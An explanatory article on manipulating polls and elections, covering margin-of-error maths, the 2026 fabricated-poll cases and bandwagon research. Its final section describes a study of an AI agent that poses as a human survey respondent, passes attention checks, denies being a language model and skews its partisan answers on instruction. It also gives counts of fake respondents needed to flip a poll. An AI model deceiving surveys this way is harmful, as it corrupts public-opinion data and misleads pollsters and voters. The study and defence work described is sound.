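# Manipulation of polls and elections by increasingly capable AI

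## How polls and elections measure opinion, and where they can be manipulated

Pollsters question a small part of a population to estimate what all of it thinks. In an election, officials count the choices of everyone who votes, and the result decides who holds office. People with a stake in the result have long tried to manipulate both. They have kept opponents off the ballot, worded poll questions to get the answers they wanted, added fake votes and announced made-up totals. They can now also use AI systems that write, converse and fill in forms much as people do. How much these systems help depends on which part of the poll or election an attacker targets.

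### From a sample to an estimate

In July 2026 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, asked 3,554 US adults about the coming midterm elections. From their answers, it estimated that 55% of the country's more than 260 million adults were confident that the elections would be fair and accurate, compared with 61% before the 2024 elections (Pew Research Center, 2026).

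Pew's small sample can represent the whole country because of how Pew recruits it. Pew picks addresses at random from a list of nearly every home in the country and invites the people who live there by letter. Nobody can ask to join. Statisticians call the result a probability sample. Its main advantage, the book chapter *Modern Polling* explains, is that as a random sample grows, it comes to resemble the population in every characteristic, including those the pollster never thought to measure.

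A random sample will still differ a little from the population by luck. The margin of error puts a size on that luck. If a share p of n respondents gives some answer, then

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the typical distance between the sample's figure and the true one, and 95% of possible samples fall within 1.96 times that distance. The margin is widest at p = 0.5, so pollsters usually quote it there, and ABC News's polling standards give the formula with that value. For 1,500 respondents, 0.25/1,500 is 0.000167, its square root is 0.0129, and 1.96 times that is 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. Halving the margin requires four times as many respondents. In a two-candidate race, the margin on the lead is about double, 5 points here, because a sample with too many supporters of one candidate has equally too few of the other.

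For Pew's 3,554 respondents, the formula gives a margin of error of 1.6 points. Pew Research Center reports 1.9 in its methodology, mainly because of weighting, which corrects for some kinds of people being more likely to respond than others. Suppose that graduates make up 40% of adults but 60% of respondents, and that 70% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates favour a policy. A plain average of the answers puts support at 58%. Giving each graduate a weight of two-thirds and each non-graduate a weight of one and a half brings support to 52%, which is correct if the non-graduates who answered think like those who didn't. That assumption matters a great deal because the response rate for the July survey was 3%, after allowing for everyone who declined to join Pew's panel or later left it.

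Many pollsters do not draw a random sample. In an opt-in poll, respondents volunteer, usually through an advertisement or a website that pays for completed surveys, and the pollster weights the responses so that the sample resembles the public. This method is cheap and explains much of the growth in the number of organisations running national election polls in the United States, which more than doubled between 2000 and 2022, according to Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024). But nobody knows the chance that a given person will see the advertisement and sign up, and the formula above requires that chance. *Sampling Methods for Political Polling* (2022), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), therefore warns that quoting a margin of sampling error for such a poll may mislead.

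In 2021, Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to three probability panels and three opt-in samples, then checked the answers against 28 figures from government surveys and records. Pew's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports an average error of 2.6 points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. But all three probability panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while two of the opt-in samples came within a point. Pew acknowledges that recent election polls are an exception to the general rule that probability panels are more accurate.

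### What the margin of error leaves out

Polls can also be wrong for reasons other than chance. The list from which pollsters draw a sample may omit people, certain groups may decline to take part, and respondents may misread a question or misreport what they think. Several studies cited by Pew suggest that the total error in a typical poll is closer to twice the stated margin. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) points out that nobody can give an exact figure because pollsters cannot measure these other errors.

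The margin of error formula also doesn't account for deliberate manipulation. Suppose 1,500 genuine respondents to an opt-in poll split evenly between two candidates, and someone adds 79 fake respondents who all choose the same candidate. That candidate's share rises from 50% to 52.5%. This shift is as large as the margin of error, which the pollster would still report as about 2.5 points.

A bigger sample reduces chance error but not the error caused by fake respondents. If 5% of respondents are fakes who all back the same candidate, a poll of a tied race will overstate that candidate's share by 2.5 points, whether it has 1,500 respondents or 150,000. Averaging polls does not remove this error either. Ten sound polls of 1,500 people have a combined chance error of about 0.8 points, but if all ten drew on panels with the same 5% of fakes, the average would still be off by 2.5 points.

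### How an election differs from a poll

An election has no sampling error, because officials count every valid ballot. They also keep a list of eligible voters and allow one ballot per name, whereas an online pollster often has only the respondent's word for who is answering. An election is also binding, so the loser has to accept the result. *The Menu of Manipulation* (Schedler, 2002), an essay on how authoritarian governments hold elections without risking defeat, treats citizens' binding choice of rulers as what distinguishes an election from a market survey.

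Despite that force, an election provides little detail about public opinion. It does not show why people voted as they did or whether they agree with everything the winner proposed, as the Pew survey adviser Scott Keeter observes in *Polling course overview*, and a third or more of the American public typically does not vote. Polls can provide some of the missing information.

Pollsters who measure voting intentions learn how far off they were within days, when the votes are counted. Keeter cites a broad international study in which polls taken shortly before an election missed a party's or candidate's support by less than 2 points on average. In 2020, American national polls overstated Joe Biden's lead by 3.9 points, the worst such error in forty years. Polls about issues such as taxes or foreign aid have no election result to be checked against. The closest substitute is a second pollster's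 poll that puts the same question to a different sample.

### Six points of attack

An attacker can manipulate a poll or election at six points: whose opinions count, what is asked, who answers, what they believe, how answers are combined, and what is reported. Schedler's list for elections has seven links and includes most of the same points. Two of his links concern whether the winner gets real power, which applies to a poll only once someone has promised to act on it. The risk researcher Seth Baum uses three broader categories, standing, measurement and aggregation, for schemes that would build public values into AI.

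Governments have often fixed results by deciding who can vote. Literacy tests and poll taxes kept most Black citizens in much of the American South from voting until the 1960s. Schedler notes that open legal exclusion has since become hard to defend, so rulers now prefer informal ways of keeping people from the polls. Pollsters make a milder version of the same decision when they guess, before an election, which respondents will vote. A different guess produces a different result from the same interviews.

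The wording of a question can matter as much as the sample. In 1994, 55% of Americans agreed that military strength was the best way to ensure peace. Keeter reports that only 36% chose that statement in another poll taken at the same time, which offered it alongside one in favour of good diplomacy. The equivalent on a ballot paper is the list of candidates. Presidents in Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya and Zambia wrote nationality rules that kept their most serious rivals off the ballot.

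Ballot stuffing is the classic way to manipulate who is counted in an election. Bogus respondents can distort opt-in polls in a similar way, though so far their usual motive has been money. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, surveyed 11,114 opt-in respondents in November 2024 and included four questions meant to catch bogus answers, about a social network that does not exist, payments from a government agency that closed in 1920, a visit to the International Space Station, and service on a rare class of icebreaker. About 18% said yes to at least one. Such respondents can produce false findings. In a 2023 opt-in poll, 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth; when Pew repeated the question on its probability panel, the figure was 3%.

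Fraudulent respondents concentrate in opt-in surveys because they can earn more there. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on AI and polling, Courtney Kennedy, Pew's head of survey methods, calculates that five automated accounts, each completing 200 opt-in surveys a day at $1 apiece, could bring in $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's own panel gets fewer than two surveys a month at about $11 each, so a cheat would make at most about $22 a month. Someone more interested in influencing the results than in the fee could enter an opt-in poll the same way.

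Propaganda targets what people believe. Schedler describes incumbents who fill the state media with their own message and harass private outlets into ignoring the opposition. Propaganda is the hardest attack to define, since honest campaigners also try to change minds. It is also hard to detect from the result, because the count or poll may accurately record what people have come to think. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues call AI's effects on citizens' ability to make informed choices "epistemic" and its effects on the machinery of elections "material".

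Results can be manipulated when votes or poll answers are combined. If fifty voters are split into five districts of ten, a party with only twenty supporters can win three of the five seats when the boundaries put six of them in each of three districts and one in each of the other two. Drawing boundaries to favor a party is called gerrymandering. In a poll, the estimates similarly depend on how much weight each answer gets, and OPRE (2024), a US government research office, reports a concern among researchers that someone could manipulate the weighting of opt-in samples.

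Results can also be falsified at the last stage, when they are announced. During the count of the 1986 presidential election in the Philippines, about thirty of the official computer operators walked out, saying that the totals on the public board did not match their own. A pollster can go further and publish percentages from interviews that never took place.

An attacker needs to compromise only one of the six links. Schedler compares breaking democratic rules to multiplying by zero, because a gross violation at any one link makes the others worthless, however sound they are. Polls are less fragile, because a small distortion may leave the broad picture intact, but an attacker can still ignore the well-guarded points and look for a weak one.

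### Why a good description can fail once it decides something

Pew's figure for confidence in the midterms is useful partly because nobody gains much by changing it. Suppose Congress had promised to pay for hand counts in every county if the figure fell below 50%. Campaigners for hand counts could then try to lower it by making about 13 million adults lose confidence. If the figure came from an opt-in poll of 1,500 people, they could also add about 150 fake respondents.

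An optimiser is any person, organisation or AI system that searches for the actions that best achieve a goal, such as a particular poll or election result. The campaigners in this example are optimisers, and the poll is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy stops tracking what it stands in for once people use it as a goal. The British economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, and his original version concerned statistical regularities that collapse when an authority tries to use them for control (Steele, 1999, *What is Goodhart's Law?*). The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Strathern on the auditing of British universities. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim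 and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several ways this happens.

Even a well-made poll can be manipulated, and this doesn't depend on bad luck. Pollsters validate their methods under ordinary conditions, when respondents have no particular reason to give answers that misrepresent public opinion. Errors under those conditions are fairly small and point in various directions. An optimiser tries one action after another and keeps whatever moves the poll result, and the easiest way to move it may leave public opinion unchanged.

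The psychologist Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, drew the same conclusion about social statistics in general: the more weight they carry in decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt them. In a school experiment in Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test scores taught the answers to questions in the final test, which an outside evaluator discovered. Campbell also noted that people trusted Chicago's census figures more than its voting figures, even though the vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided jobs, money and power, while the census had until recently decided little. Campbell expected that once officials used opinion surveys to judge public services, people would organise campaigns to influence the answers and try something like ballot stuffing.

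In the 2016 presidential campaign, American television networks used an average of recent polls to choose which Republicans would appear in their prime-time debates. AAPOR cautioned against this because the gaps between some candidates, often tenths of a point, were well within the margin of error. With gaps that small, a few dozen friendly respondents could also have greatly helped a candidate near the cut-off.

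More capability may not help an attacker equally at all six points of attack. Software can fill in questionnaires and write campaign messages for a tiny fraction of what people would charge, but redrawing a district still takes a legislature or a commission, and stuffing a paper ballot box takes somebody in the room. Several recent cases offer evidence about which attacks get easier as the attacker gets more capable, beginning with one that required hardly any capability.

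## Fabricated polls in the 2026 US midterm elections

In 2026 two groups published polls of American elections after interviewing few voters, if any. They made up the results instead of rewording questions or adding fake respondents. Median Strategies fooled a mayor's campaign and several news outlets for a few days. Wedgewood Polls lasted four months and got more than a dozen polls into the averages that journalists, donors and campaigns follow.

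### Median Strategies

Median Strategies appeared in the summer with surveys of the Los Angeles mayoral race, the Nevada governor's race and Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor. Its Wisconsin survey put Francesca Hong, a democratic socialist, 23 points ahead of David Crowley, and its Los Angeles survey put Mayor Karen Bass nearly 12 points ahead of city council member Nithya Raman, according to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026).

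The Los Angeles release looked genuine. Median claimed to have questioned 560 voters between 30 July and 5 August, with a margin of error of 4.1 points, according to a summary of the Los Angeles Times's reporting in *Mysterious Polling Firm Closes After Releasing Fake Poll Results* (2026). That margin is correct for 560 people, but anyone can calculate it from the sample size without interviewing voters.

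Some of the findings were odd. Mountain View Voice's *A fake poll fooled the LA mayor's campaign* (2026) points out that Median showed Bass winning over most supporters of Spencer Pratt, a Republican who had run in the first round, even though she had low approval ratings. Her campaign shared the poll anyway, and the California Post and several local broadcasters covered it. Noah Goldberg, a Los Angeles Times reporter, then kept asking questions and asked to speak to Median's pollster. On 17 August Median withdrew everything and called the project a "short-term social experiment". Reporters had suspected a scheme to move prices on prediction markets, where people bet on election results, but Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) reports that the 21-year-old man behind the project denied trying to profit.

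Ordinary vetting had already kept Median's polls out of the best-known polling averages. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that The New York Times excluded them because they did not meet its basic requirements.

Comparing Median's Wisconsin survey with other polls would not have exposed it as fabricated. The survey showed Hong leading the primary by 23 points, and Crowley won by half a point, but Murphy (2026) notes that more reputable polls had found a similar lead for Hong. When real polls are wrong, a fabricated poll with similar figures does not stand out for its error.

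### How Wedgewood Polls passed vetting

In June, Wedgewood released its first poll, of a Senate primary in Louisiana. FiftyPlusOne then asked the firm who its people were and how they worked. FiftyPlusOne is a poll aggregator, a site that collects polls by many firms and publishes averages, and was founded by former staff of the data-journalism site FiveThirtyEight.

Wedgewood supplied two names. FiftyPlusOne confirmed that one belonged to someone with polling experience, and it found nothing unusual in the firm's methodology statement (Radcliffe, Morris and Burton, 2026, *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*). Wedgewood also described its start-up capital and its plans. It answered questions from The New York Times about who the pollsters were, how they found, contacted and weighted respondents, and who paid for the work (Greenwood, 2026, *'It's Misinformation'*).

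These checks showed that Wedgewood could describe a poll competently, but not that it had conducted one. Even the check on names may have failed, since Talking Points Memo's *New Developments in the Expanding “Wedgewood” Polling Scandal!* (2026) raises the possibility that the forgers impersonated real people.

RealClearPolitics told the Washington Post that it excluded Wedgewood because the firm had no track record, no staff list, no history on social media and a website that looked like a placeholder. *Another fraudulent pollster is out of business* (Clement, 2026) quotes that reply and reports that firms naming no staff on their websites, including Wedgewood, produced 14% of the polls in the Times's tracking of competitive Senate races and of national support for Congress. Excluding all of these firms would probably have removed some genuine polls from the averages.

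A fake poll has more influence where there are few real ones. A poll that overstates a candidate's lead by 10 points raises the average lead by 1 point in a simple average of ten polls, and by 5 points in an average of two. Wedgewood's October survey of the Mississippi Senate race appeared to be the only poll of that race since August, according to Talking Points Memo's *New Entrant Pollster Was Publishing All Fake Polls* (2026).

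### From the averages to chatbots

Wedgewood's figures also reached people who never visited a polling website. Innovating for the Public Good and the consultancy Dewey Square Group had been asking seven services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and ordinary Google search, common voter questions about 63 competitive races. They collected 151,872 answers between 24 July and 20 October. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that 869 of these answers quoted a Wedgewood poll, spread over 15 races and nearly every day of the period.

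None of the 869 answers cited Wedgewood's own website. The figures came through aggregators. 270toWin's polling tables were cited in 481 answers and Pollsmax's in 465, with many answers citing more than one site. RealClearPolling's tables were cited in 261, although the aggregator that owns the site says it never listed Wedgewood. Those answers may have taken the Wedgewood figure from another site and cited RealClearPolling for other polls.

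Copilot gave 298 of the answers, ChatGPT 258 and Gemini only 13. In the Georgia races, 34 of 122 answers presented Wedgewood's poll as the latest available, and the reviewers found none that cast doubt on the pollster.

The 869 answers are about 0.6% of the total, but the share was higher in the affected races, because the total includes 48 races in which Wedgewood's numbers never appeared. The researchers asked the questions themselves, so their count does not show how many voters saw a false figure. The count also ends on the day Wedgewood confessed, so it does not show how quickly the services dropped the polls. Chatbots make other kinds of mistakes about elections, but in this case most of them accurately repeated sources that a careful reader would also have trusted.

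### How FiftyPlusOne caught Wedgewood

The Mississippi poll led to Wedgewood's exposure. It showed the Republican senator Cindy Hyde-Smith only 4 points ahead of the Democrat Scott Colom. Wedgewood released it hours after a well-known forecaster had unexpectedly rated the race as slightly more competitive. FiftyPlusOne had already heard rumours about the firm, but now a source sent evidence. FiftyPlusOne asked Wedgewood for the raw data and received it on 15 October, according to Radcliffe and colleagues.

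Wedgewood said it had found its respondents through Pollfish, a company that recruits people through websites and mobile apps. To see what a genuine Pollfish data file looked like, FiftyPlusOne paid the company $900 for 600 interviews in Mississippi, using Wedgewood's questionnaire.

| | FiftyPlusOne's Pollfish file | Wedgewood's file |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black respondents, before weighting | 48% and 48% | 67% and 31% |
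| Respondent ID | nine or ten digits, about half with a hyphen in front | nine digits, never a hyphen |
| Interview number | rises with the time of submission | unrelated to the time of submission |

The racial mix in Wedgewood's poll was suspiciously close to that of Mississippi's population, which is roughly 60% white and 37% Black. Wedgewood claimed to have achieved this without setting quotas. Its data therefore needed little weighting. The poll's design effect, the factor by which weighting increases the variance of an estimate, was 1.18, which widens the margin of error by about 9%. For validated voters in the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey, the design effect was 2.4, which widens the margin by about 55%.

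Chance could explain a good racial mix, but not the ID numbers. If half of all genuine IDs begin with a hyphen, the chance that 20 in a row would lack one is about one in a million. Pollfish confirmed how its numbering works, and a file from another customer matched FiftyPlusOne's.

FiftyPlusOne asked Wedgewood about these discrepancies on 19 October. The next day, before the investigation appeared, Wedgewood announced that it had invented nearly all its polls as an experiment on how little the media scrutinize polls. It maintained that one crowdfunded poll in Nebraska was real. The New York Times then removed 15 Wedgewood polls and Decision Desk HQ removed 17, according to *‘It killed us’* (Shmilovitz, 2026).

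The claim that the polls were an experiment is hard to believe, since the confession came only when exposure was hours away. Nobody has established the real motive. Talking Points Memo suspects a mixture of politics and betting. The pollster Roth Smith (2026) also mentions prediction markets in *How Wedgewood’s sham polls fooled the media*, but calls the motives murky.

There is no public evidence that AI produced either firm's numbers. FiftyPlusOne has said that AI tools make it easier to fake convincing paperwork, and one of its founders makes the same point in *A troubling trend of fake polls* (Morris, 2026), but both were describing forgery in general. One person with a laptop could have carried out either scheme in 2010, since a spreadsheet can generate random nine-digit IDs and plausible percentages.

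### Doctored polls in Austria

Austrian prosecutors have alleged a more ambitious scheme, in which politicians used polls to take over a party and then a government. In 2016 Sebastian Kurz was Austria's foreign minister and a rival to the leader of his conservative party. Prosecutors allege that Kurz's allies in the finance ministry used public money to pay for polls slanted in his favour, and that the tabloid *Österreich* published them while the ministry bought advertising in the paper. Kurz became party leader in May 2017 and chancellor that December.

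Police searched the chancellery and the finance ministry in October 2021, and Kurz resigned as chancellor within days. The pollster, Sabine Beinschab, confessed and became a cooperating witness. Kurz has always denied wrongdoing. In May 2025 a Vienna appeal court acquitted him in a separate case about testimony to a parliamentary inquiry. At that point prosecutors had not charged him over the polls.

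If the allegations are right, the people involved controlled the money, the pollster and the newspaper, so the polls didn't have to pass any outside vetting. Investigators found the scheme through text messages on an official's phone, not through anything in the polls. The polls also had to persuade only party officials, who choose the leader and want one who can win, rather than the whole electorate.

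### Does a false poll change votes?

Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, believes that Wedgewood ended her campaign for the Democratic nomination for the US Senate. In late June, Wedgewood published a poll showing her support in single digits. Her fundraising "dried up", she wrote, and reporters began calling to ask whether she would quit, which she later did. But a June poll by Mitchell Research also had her at 6%, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The news outlet that Mitchell named as its client had rejected that poll over its methods. Donors may have been reacting to both polls, or to a campaign that was already failing.

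The bandwagon effect is a shift of support towards whoever appears to be winning, and the underdog effect is a shift towards whoever appears to be losing. Some of the strongest evidence comes from a change in French law. Until 2005, several French overseas territories voted after the media had announced the result from mainland France. A reform moved their vote to the day before the mainland voted. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller, Page and Torgler, 2015) compared elections before and after the reform and estimated that knowing the result had cut turnout by about 11 percentage points. Those who still voted were also more likely to choose the winner. These voters knew the result almost for certain, though, so a single poll from an unfamiliar firm should have a much weaker effect.

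Farjam (2021) tested the effect of polls more directly, in an online experiment where participants voted on which real political organisations would receive money. When participants saw a poll before voting, the leading options received about 7% more of the vote on average. The participants had little at stake, and many probably had weaker loyalties than voters in a national election.

Results from real party politics are weaker. Van der Meer, Hakhverdian and Aaldering (2016) ran a large survey experiment in the Netherlands using real poll results. Seeing the standings alone had no clear effect on which party people intended to vote for, but some respondents moved towards a party when the text emphasised that it was gaining. A forger might therefore do better with a surprising trend than with a large lead, and Roth Smith says journalists prefer surprising polls.

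Voters may not discount polls enough even when they know the polls are biased. In *Can Biased Polls Distort Electoral Results?* (2023), Boukouras, Jennings, Li and Maniadis held laboratory elections with genuine polls, but showed some groups only the polls most favourable to one candidate. That candidate did better, even when participants knew how the experimenters had picked the polls.

Based on these studies, a few fake polls are unlikely to swing a general election between two well-known parties. Primaries are more vulnerable. The candidates often agree on most issues, so voters have less reason to stick with one, and supporters of a candidate who seems unable to win have good reason to switch. Donors and party officials switch for the same reason, and they are few enough that one widely shared poll can reach most of them.

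### Simon's argument about published forecasts

The economist Herbert Simon showed in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954) that a published election forecast can be accurate even if publishing it changes how people vote.

Let P be the share of the vote that a pollster publicly predicts for a candidate, and let f(P) be the share the candidate gets after voters react to the prediction. The forecast comes true if f(P) = P. Both shares lie between 0 and 1, so f(P) − P cannot be negative at P = 0 or positive at P = 1. If f is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the vote, then f(P) − P must equal zero for some P from 0 to 1, so at least one forecast would come true after voters react to it.

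Suppose a candidate would get 52% with no forecast, and every point by which the forecast exceeds 50% adds a fifth of a point:

f(P) = 0.52 + 0.2 × (P − 0.5)

If a pollster publishes 52%, the candidate gets 52.4%. Publishing 52.5% would match the result exactly, but in practice nobody knows f well enough to make this correction.

By the same equation, a forger who wants to bring the candidate down to 50% must publish a figure of 40%, 12 points below the candidate's true support. If each point of the forecast moves the vote by only a twentieth of a point, the forger must publish 10%, which nobody would believe.

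Simon's argument guarantees at least one self-fulfilling forecast, but there may be several. A primary candidate might get 20% of the vote if donors thought the campaign viable and 5% if they did not. A poll showing either figure would then come true. A forger who published the lower figure would drive away donors and look accurate on election day. Pollsters usually establish credibility by matching election results, but that test is unreliable when the poll helped produce the result.

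### What a more capable forger could fix

Carelessness has long exposed people who fabricate polls. According to Morris, the firm Research 2000 faked its daily tracking poll for the website Daily Kos for more than a year. In 2010, Grebner, Weissman and Weissman compared the poll's percentages for men and women. In 776 of 778 pairs, both figures were even or both were odd, which should happen about half the time. The firm's owner denied inventing data. A person making up numbers can easily leave such a pattern, but a basic random-number generator would not.

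Most of what exposed Median and Wedgewood would be about as easy to fix. An AI system can write staff biographies and months of social media posts, and answer a reporter's technical questions. FiftyPlusOne now plans to meet new pollsters in person or by video call and to examine more of their raw data. A synthetic face and voice might get through a video call, but an in-person meeting would still require an accomplice.

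Wedgewood could have avoided the problem with the ID numbers by spending $900 on a real survey. A forger who buys one gets real IDs, real timestamps and a realistically lopsided sample, and then needs to change only some of the answers about voting. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that one pollster admitted doing this in Florida's primary for governor, moving respondents to another candidate because the results "did not align with our read of the race". To catch such changes, an aggregator would have to get the file directly from the company that collected the answers. Fake respondents could still corrupt that file.

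A second poll of the same race offers limited protection against a fabricated one. With 600 respondents per poll, the margin of error is about 8 points on a two-candidate lead and about 11 points on the difference between two polls' leads, so a forger who shifts the lead by 5 points would usually go unnoticed. Forging polls in many races is riskier. Over 15 races, with one honest poll of each for comparison, the margin of error on the average difference falls to about 3 points, so a constant 5-point bias would stand out. Even then, it might be mistaken for an honest firm's lean towards one party, and a forger could hide the pattern by spreading the polls across several invented firms.

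FiftyPlusOne began its investigation after someone tipped it off. Large frauds involve people who may reveal them, and there would be fewer such people if an AI system did the work of a whole fake polling firm.

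## AI agents posing as respondents in online polls

Someone who wants a false poll result can add a few fake answers to a real poll instead of inventing one, and anyone who checks the pollster's staff, methods and data will find a genuine survey. Cheats already fill in opt-in polls for the reward, but many answer so carelessly that pollsters can spot them. An AI agent can read each question and give a sensible answer. Days before the November 2026 midterms, Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, named fake respondents among the problems pollsters faced, but maintained that polls had not become worse.

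### An agent that passes the usual checks

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) tests whether standard survey checks stop a "synthetic respondent", an AI agent that fills in a survey while passing as a person. One part of the agent Westwood built reads the questions and enters the answers. A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini in the main tests, decides what to answer.

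For each survey, the program gives the agent a new persona, with an age, sex, race, education, income, home state and party. It also records the agent's answers so that later ones are consistent with earlier ones. One agent playing an 88-year-old woman said she had children but spent no time at children's sports events because hers had grown up. The rents that agents reported rose with their personas' incomes, from an average of $591 a month in the lowest bracket to $2,154 in the highest.

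Survey companies use attention checks to catch people who aren't reading. These are questions any careful reader will get right, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer. Westwood took 20 of them from published research and had an AI agent answer each one as 300 personas. The agent made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also never claimed to have visited the moon or to live in a town that does not exist.

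Other checks ask for something a language model can do easily and most people cannot, such as reciting the US Constitution or writing a program in FORTRAN. The agent declined 97.7% of these requests. It attempted a calculus problem most often, and most of the personas it used when attempting one of these tasks had a postgraduate degree. When Westwood asked it to type 17 if it was human and the first five digits of pi if it was a language model, it typed 17 every time.

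Westwood wrote a single prompt of about 500 words for the agent, refined it on questions about superhuman abilities and on open-ended questions, and then left it unchanged for everything else. The agent's refusals to perform superhuman feats are therefore weaker evidence than its results on the attention checks, for which it had no special preparation. Its answers on US state capitals also revealed it as an AI, since it named about 75% of them correctly, far more than most people could.

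To save time, Westwood took most of the answers straight from the language model, without having the agent enter them on a web page. The 99.8% therefore measures how good the answers were, not how often survey software would notice anything odd in how the agent typed or moved around the page. Westwood did document a complete run on Qualtrics, a widely used survey platform.

Westwood biased the agent's answers with a single added instruction, which told it to favour one party but still report its own party affiliation truthfully.

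| Share of agents who | No instruction | Told to favour Democrats | Told to favour Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| would vote Democratic for president in 2028 | 56% | 99% | 3% |
| would vote Republican for president in 2028 | 38% | 1% | 97% |
| approve of Donald Trump | 34% | 0% | 98% |

The share of agents calling themselves Republicans stayed between 23% and 27% throughout, so a pollster who checked the sample's party balance would have seen nothing wrong. When Westwood gave the agents a similar instruction, never to answer in a way that was negative towards China, the share naming China as America's main military rival fell from 86% to 12%.

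A sample made up entirely of such agents would look absurd. Westwood is concerned about injection, in which an attacker adds a few fake answers to a larger set of genuine ones to shift the total.

### How many fake answers reverse a lead

Suppose candidate A leads candidate B by a share d among n genuine respondents. A then has n × d more supporters in the sample than B. Each fake respondent who chooses B reduces that gap by one, so B takes the lead once

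number of fakes > n × d

Westwood collected seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign and calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have changed the leader in each. The polls averaged 1,599 respondents. In a poll of that size, 10 and 52 people are equal to leads of about 0.6 and 3.3 points. A 1-point lead is just under 16 people, so 16 fake respondents would reverse it.

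A lead that small was already within the margin of error, so reversing it should change a careful reader's view less than it changes the headline. Westwood therefore also calculated how many fake respondents would put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error, and got 55 to 97. Those figures fit the margin on one candidate's share, which is about 2.5 points for a poll of this size. The margin on a lead is about twice as large, and exceeding it would take roughly 93 to 137 fakes. Even 137 would be only 8% of the sample with the fakes included.

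The formula counts every answer equally, but weighting gives more influence to a fake respondent who claims to belong to a group that rarely responds. If each fake had a weight of 1.5, about 11 could have the same effect as 16 unweighted ones.

Westwood also considered an attacker who could get into only five of the ten polls in an average. Just under 30 fake respondents in a sample of 1,500 move a poll's lead by nearly 2 points, and doing this in five polls moves the ten-poll average by nearly 1 point. Fewer than 150 fake respondents across the five polls could therefore make a 1-point lead look like a tie. None of the five polls would stand out, because a 2-point shift is well within normal sampling error.

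Westwood estimates that it costs about 5 cents to have an AI agent complete a survey that typically pays $1.50, so an attacker could make a profit. But the formula counts only fake respondents that reach the sample, and the attacker first has to get them there.

### Completing a survey and surviving in a panel

Many opt-in polls draw their respondents from a panel of people who have signed up to take surveys. Suppose a panel has 100,000 members and a pollster picks 1,600 of them at random. To get 16 fake respondents into that poll, an attacker would need about 1,000 accounts on the panel and would have to keep all of them in good standing until the pollster chose some.

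Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, mainly object that Westwood showed an agent could complete a survey it was given, but not that it could join a panel, take part repeatedly and remain undetected. Panel companies can compare a member's answers over months, check devices and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. An agent that passes every question in one survey may still fail those checks.

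Two of the five people behind this objection have ties to Prolific, which sells researchers access to survey respondents. Andrew Gordon works there and David Rothschild used to advise it. *PNAS*, which published Westwood's study, rejected their reply in May 2026, and they then posted it themselves. However, their point about panels does not depend on trusting them, and Westwood had partly conceded it. He notes in his paper that attackers would need accounts and the panel would have to select them. He thinks the most exposed polls are those that recruit anyone who happens to be visiting a website or app.

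The panel company Verasight describes its own defences in *Solving the existential threat of large language models to online survey research*. To run an agent on its panel, someone would need a phone number from a major US carrier and personal details that match public records, such as the voter file. They would also have to take surveys consistently from the place where they registered and avoid implausible changes in age or family size between surveys. Gordon adds in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* that good panels allow one account per person and limit how many surveys each can take, which makes cheating less profitable.

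These checks make it expensive to create a thousand fake respondents, but they do less to stop a real person from signing up, passing every identity check and then letting an AI agent answer. Westwood makes this point about checking identity documents at the start of a survey, and it also applies to proof of personhood, a credential showing that an account belongs to one real person. However, an attacker who relied on real people would have to recruit and pay them, and any of them could reveal the scheme.

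Westwood published the code that generates the agent's answers, along with the analysis, but withheld the scripts that enter those answers into Qualtrics, to prevent misuse. Rothschild and colleagues also complain that nobody can verify the central claims because Westwood withheld the code, but this is only partly right. Other researchers can check the 99.8% figure, though they cannot easily test the complete agent against a panel's defences. Gordon has invited Westwood to run it against Prolific's defences.

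Gordon's other criticism is that Westwood never compared the agent's answers with those of real people, which Westwood acknowledges. This would be a serious flaw if the agent were meant to imitate the public, but an attacker only needs answers that pollsters will not throw out.

### How common AI agents are

Rothschild and colleagues argue that nobody has demonstrated real damage outside the laboratory. Westwood and Samuel Frederick had offered some evidence early in 2026, in a *PNAS* reply to other researchers. They audited one survey platform, using typing speed and pasted text as signs of AI, and concluded that contamination was real and substantial. Rothschild and colleagues object that Westwood and Frederick did not provide the audit's questionnaire, sampling procedure or analysis. They also see no sign that the pair first took the usual steps to discourage people from using AI.

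Pasted text is an ambiguous sign of an AI agent. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants from Prolific tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Many of them may have been people asking a chatbot for help with one answer. That can spoil a study of how people write or reason, but it is a different problem from an agent answering a poll as a made-up voter.

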